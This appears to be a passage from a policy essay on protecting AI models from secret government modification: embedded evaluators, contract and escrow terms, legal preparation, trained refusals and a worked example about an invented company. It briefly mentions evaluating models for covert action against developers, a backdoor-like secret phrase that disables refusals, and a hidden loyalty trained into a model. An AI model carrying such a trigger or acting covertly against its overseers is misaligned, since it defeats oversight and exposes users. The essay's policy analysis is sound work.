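In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reasoned that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders should therefore examine the evidence and report their conclusions, it argued. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams.

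A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Evaluator | Assignment | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, with six staff | Anthropic can redact material in agreed categories, and decides what belongs in them |
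| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models work covertly against their developer, with six staff over four months | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to use what employees say, unless it can establish the fact another way |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour over six weeks, without pay | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

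The right to publish has already proved useful. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered to its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly what limited its work. That right could act as a canary, because an evaluator that suddenly loses access to a model can report the loss even if it can't report the reason.

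Probably none of these evaluators would notice a change made for a government. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models "during training and internal use", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce's terms don't mention government versions, and neither do any of the titles on METR's list of publications up to November 2026. Clipper's reviewers had a similarly limited scope. They reported on the cipher, but Blaze attacked the checksum.

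Evaluators would probably learn of a secret agreement from an employee or a document, but they have limited access to both. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read its internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Some of these rules have legitimate security reasons, but an employee worried about a secret deal with a government would be unlikely to want the company involved in the conversation.

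Some critics think the whole approach is too weak. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed the social ties. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that the science is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's private judgement, and wants the public to see the evidence, which would be hard with a classified model.

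A partial solution is to let evaluators examine the government version at the developer's office, before it enters a classified network. They could record the government version's hash and report in general terms how its safeguards differ from the public version's. An inspector with a security clearance could later check that the installed copy had the same hash, and would also learn whether the agency had retrained it.

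This would cost money, and every outsider with access is another target for spies. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Evaluators who depended on a government's money might also hesitate to report what that government had asked a developer to change. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

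### Contract terms

A contract mainly protects a developer against pressure from a customer, and its wording matters. OpenAI's national security lead said the company meant "all lawful use" to refer to the law at the time of signing. *All Lawful Use*, an essay based on research by readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that contracts don't usually work that way. It adds that the Pentagon can change its own policies at will, though not the laws. A developer that wants the rules in force at signing to keep applying should attach a dated copy of them to the contract.

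Terms on modification should require both sides to record any change to the installed model and stop the developer from altering it without the customer's consent. They should also let the developer reject any data, filter or code that it isn't allowed to examine. Terms on audit could give the agency's inspector general a log of how staff use the model, so that somebody outside the programme could see it even if the developer never does.

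A fixed notice period for ending a contract would help both sides. Judging by how long the Pentagon took to replace Claude, nine months' notice and help from the supplier would probably have been enough. Amodei offered such help, but the Pentagon might have trusted a contractual duty more than an offer made during an argument.

The buyer may refuse these terms. According to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the draft GSA clause would require a supplier to grant an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose, and the government's terms would override the supplier's. The government would also own any "Custom Developments", including changes that result from training. A developer that made a version with fewer refusals for one agency might therefore be unable to take it back. The law firm advises contractors, so it emphasises their side, but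 a developer should still settle who owns a special version before making one.

### Preparing for court

The Lavabit case also shows why legal preparation matters. Levison attended an early hearing without a lawyer, and when he appealed, the court declined to consider his main arguments because he had not raised them properly at the start. Yahoo did have lawyers when it challenged a secret surveillance order in 2008, but it lost, was threatened with a fine of $250,000 a day, and complied. The details stayed sealed until 2014.

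A developer should have lawyers with security clearances, a draft request for an emergency court order, and statements from engineers about what the company can and can't do. It can comply under protest and sue at once, as Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do, only if the lawyers are ready within days. This may cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year even if the company never needs the help, so smaller developers might share a service.

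Technical evidence and ordinary emails both mattered in Anthropic's case. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the government's lawyer knew of nothing that contradicted Anthropic's evidence about installed models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the emails between Amodei and Michael fill about 46 pages of the government's record. They helped show that Anthropic had negotiated in detail.

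A lawsuit can protect a developer from unlawful punishment, but it can't preserve a safeguard if the customer is free to buy a model without it. HSF Kramer's *Anthropic blacklisting blocked for now* points out that the California court's order in March did not make the Pentagon buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

### A common line among developers

A government can isolate one objecting company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, much more easily than it can isolate many. In the 1990s, most manufacturers declined to build key escrow, which had more effect than any single company's refusal would have. In 2016, dozens of technology companies supported Apple in court.

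AI developers can already cooperate on outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They could extend this cooperation by agreeing to publish the same kind of register of government requests. An agency that disliked the register could not then avoid it by switching to another large supplier.

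A joint refusal to sell is harder to defend legally and democratically than an agreement on disclosure, and it probably wouldn't last. If each of five suppliers independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, there would be a 33 percent chance that all five refused. A disclosure agreement is more likely to last because no supplier would lose a sale by keeping to it, unless the agency's real objection is to publicity.

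### Asking for a law

A developer can also ask legislators to decide whether to allow the disputed uses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with Judge Lin that the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons were not hers to answer in the case, and says Congress should answer them. Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had already written rules.

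Such a law can protect a company, as CALEA helped protect Apple in the New York iPhone case. But CALEA also required wiretap systems that companies and cryptographers disliked. A developer that asks for a law may get one that permits what it had refused to do.

An AI developer that asks for legislation should decide beforehand what it would do if the vote went against it. If it would accept the result, it should say so, since that makes its request more credible. If it would still refuse, it should explain that it is asking for legal rules on what the state may do, and that it doesn't expect a vote to change what it is willing to build.

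### The enforcement dilemma

Most of these measures leave developers with a difficult choice about who controls the model. A developer that hosts its model can enforce its limits by cutting off a customer. But the Pentagon said in court that it could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" over its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If the developer instead installs a copy on the customer's computers, the customer controls whether the model keeps running, but also controls everything else about how it is used.

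| Arrangement | How the developer's limits take effect | What the customer may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer monitors use and can cut off access | A shutdown during an operation |
| Installed copy with contract limits | The developer has to learn of a breach and go to court | Losing the next version |
| Installed copy with trained refusals | The model declines, until somebody retrains it | Refusals that the developer did not disclose |

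Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits on the Pentagon's copy and was excluded anyway. Giving up control of installed copies helped its case in California, but the appeals court relied on Anthropic's power to shape each new version.

Trained refusals work without the developer monitoring use or contacting anyone, and the customer can test them before relying on the model. They are best suited to requests that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as help with making a nerve agent. They are much less suited to limits that depend on context. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match a list of phone locations to names. The analyst might be looking for a kidnapped aid worker or identifying everyone at a protest, and an installed model may be unable to tell which from the request. A refusal broad enough to prevent the identification of protesters would also obstruct the search for the aid worker.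 Anthropic's two disputed limits depend heavily on context, which is one reason to put them in a contract.

A customer that holds the weights may also be able to remove the refusals easily. If it doesn't, it may worry about refusals it hasn't found, and the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" covers restrictions that a developer trains into a model. Trained refusals therefore don't resolve the dilemma, but they shift most of the argument to delivery. A dispute at delivery is much less dangerous than one during an operation, because the customer can still choose another model.

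A developer could make that arrangement more acceptable by listing every kind of request it has trained the model to refuse and promising not to change the delivered version. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said at the appeals hearing that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission, Bloomberg Government reports. The contract could also prohibit changes made without that permission and set penalties for them.

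The developer could go further and use escrow to protect the government as a customer. Buyers of business software sometimes require the supplier to leave its source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier stops supporting the product. An AI developer could deposit the government version of its model, and the tools needed to maintain it, on the same terms. The government could then keep using the model even if it fell out with the developer, though the deposit would need strong protection against theft. The government would still depend on the developer for better versions, as buyers of any fast-improving product do.

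### Would limits that no government can change be dangerous?

If these measures worked perfectly, a company might lock in rules that no voter had approved and no government could undo. Some of those rules would be mistakes. In a war or an epidemic, a model that refused to discuss a weapon or a pathogen might cost lives, and the developer might be slow to change it, bankrupt or hostile. A founder with political ambitions could use the same measures to protect a secret loyalty built into the model.

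This is a strong objection to permanent safeguards, and developers should not try to build them. Even for safety alone, a developer needs to be able to repair a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Most of the measures above would still allow a lawful change. If a legislature ordered one, the public log would contain a new hash and the register a new entry. The measures would prevent, or at least expose, an official making the change secretly. A government with a good reason and legal authority would lose some secrecy and time, but it could keep operational details classified, and the emergency rule for filters would let it act within hours.

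The case is harder when the law openly permits something abusive. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* argues that American law can conflict with international human rights standards, and that governments sometimes signal that they won't follow their own laws. A company may reasonably refuse to take part even when the law is against it. Its refusal doesn't bind the state, which can buy or build something else. This defense of refusal gets weaker as a developer gets further ahead of its rivals. If only one company could supply a technology the country needed to defend itself, its refusal would amount to a veto, and Congress would have a good case for overriding it under published rules with court review.

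A few refusals can safely stay fixed for much longer. Most countries have signed treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, so a model that won't help make them doesn't prevent those governments from doing anything they may legally do. Researchers who work on defences may need exceptions, which is another reason to keep a documented process for granting them. For more contested limits, a developer could set an expiry date, perhaps two years away, and publish its reasons if it renews them.

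### A worked example

Calder, an invented company with 300 employees, sells access to a hosted model, mainly to hospitals and insurers. A defence contractor asks for a copy of the model to run on a classified network, where an intelligence agency will use it to translate and summarise foreign documents. The contract would bring in 12 percent of Calder's revenue. Calder can't afford attestation hardware or its own lawyers with security clearances, so it sets up a register and a shared legal service, requires three people to approve changes, and publishes hashes.

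In the first draft of the contract, the agency uses its purchasing power to replace Calder's usage policy with "any lawful use" and to ask for an irrevocable licence. Calder agrees to foreign intelligence work and promises that if a refusal blocks this work, it will fix the refusal within ten days. It keeps one limit, on building bulk profiles of its own country's citizens, and its board agrees to give up the contract if necessary. Calder keeps both drafts, the board's reasons and a list of the refusals it has disclosed.

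The agency accepts, then tests the model and returns a failing score without showing the questions. Calder suspects the test counts refusals as errors, so it asks which kinds of request failed and retrains only the agency's copy. Three people sign the change, and an outside evaluator compares the copy with the public model before delivery. The score, the kinds of request that failed and the hashes of both versions go in the register.

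In the spring Calder is about to release a more capable model, and an official calls a meeting about the model's hacking abilities. The official mentions that approval might go faster if Calder dropped its remaining limit. That limit has nothing to do with export controls, so Calder answers the security questions, offers a stronger filter and asks for any other condition in writing. That evening it sends the official a dated summary of the meeting and invites corrections. Even if the official never replies, the summary may be useful to a judge or a congressional committee.

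A few weeks later, the contractor's engineers suggest saving money by maintaining one model for everyone, with a secret phrase that turns off the refusals. They may mean well. Calder says no, because the phrase would work for anyone who learned it and would put a hidden weakness into the hospitals' version. It records the request and its decision, and reports both to its evaluator.

Then a sealed court order arrives, demanding one customer's conversations and a tool to copy that customer's future ones. Calder checks that the order is valid, hands over the conversations it still has, and challenges the demand to build the tool. It keeps a sealed file and, if the law allows, counts the order in its next transparency report. Its canary covers only changes to the public model's weights and filters, so it stays up for now. Calder will take it down if it loses the challenge and has to change either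 of them.

In the autumn the agency asks again to use the model on citizens' data, and Calder refuses. Soon afterwards a reseller's account starts sending the hosted model millions of location records with domestic addresses. Calder asks the reseller who the customer is, gets no clear answer and closes the account under a term that it had required resellers to pass on to their customers. The agency moves the work to an open-weight model, which Calder can't prevent. Calder records the dates of its refusal and the account's closure, and how the two models compared on similar tasks at the time, so that an inspector could later work out whether the refusal delayed anything.
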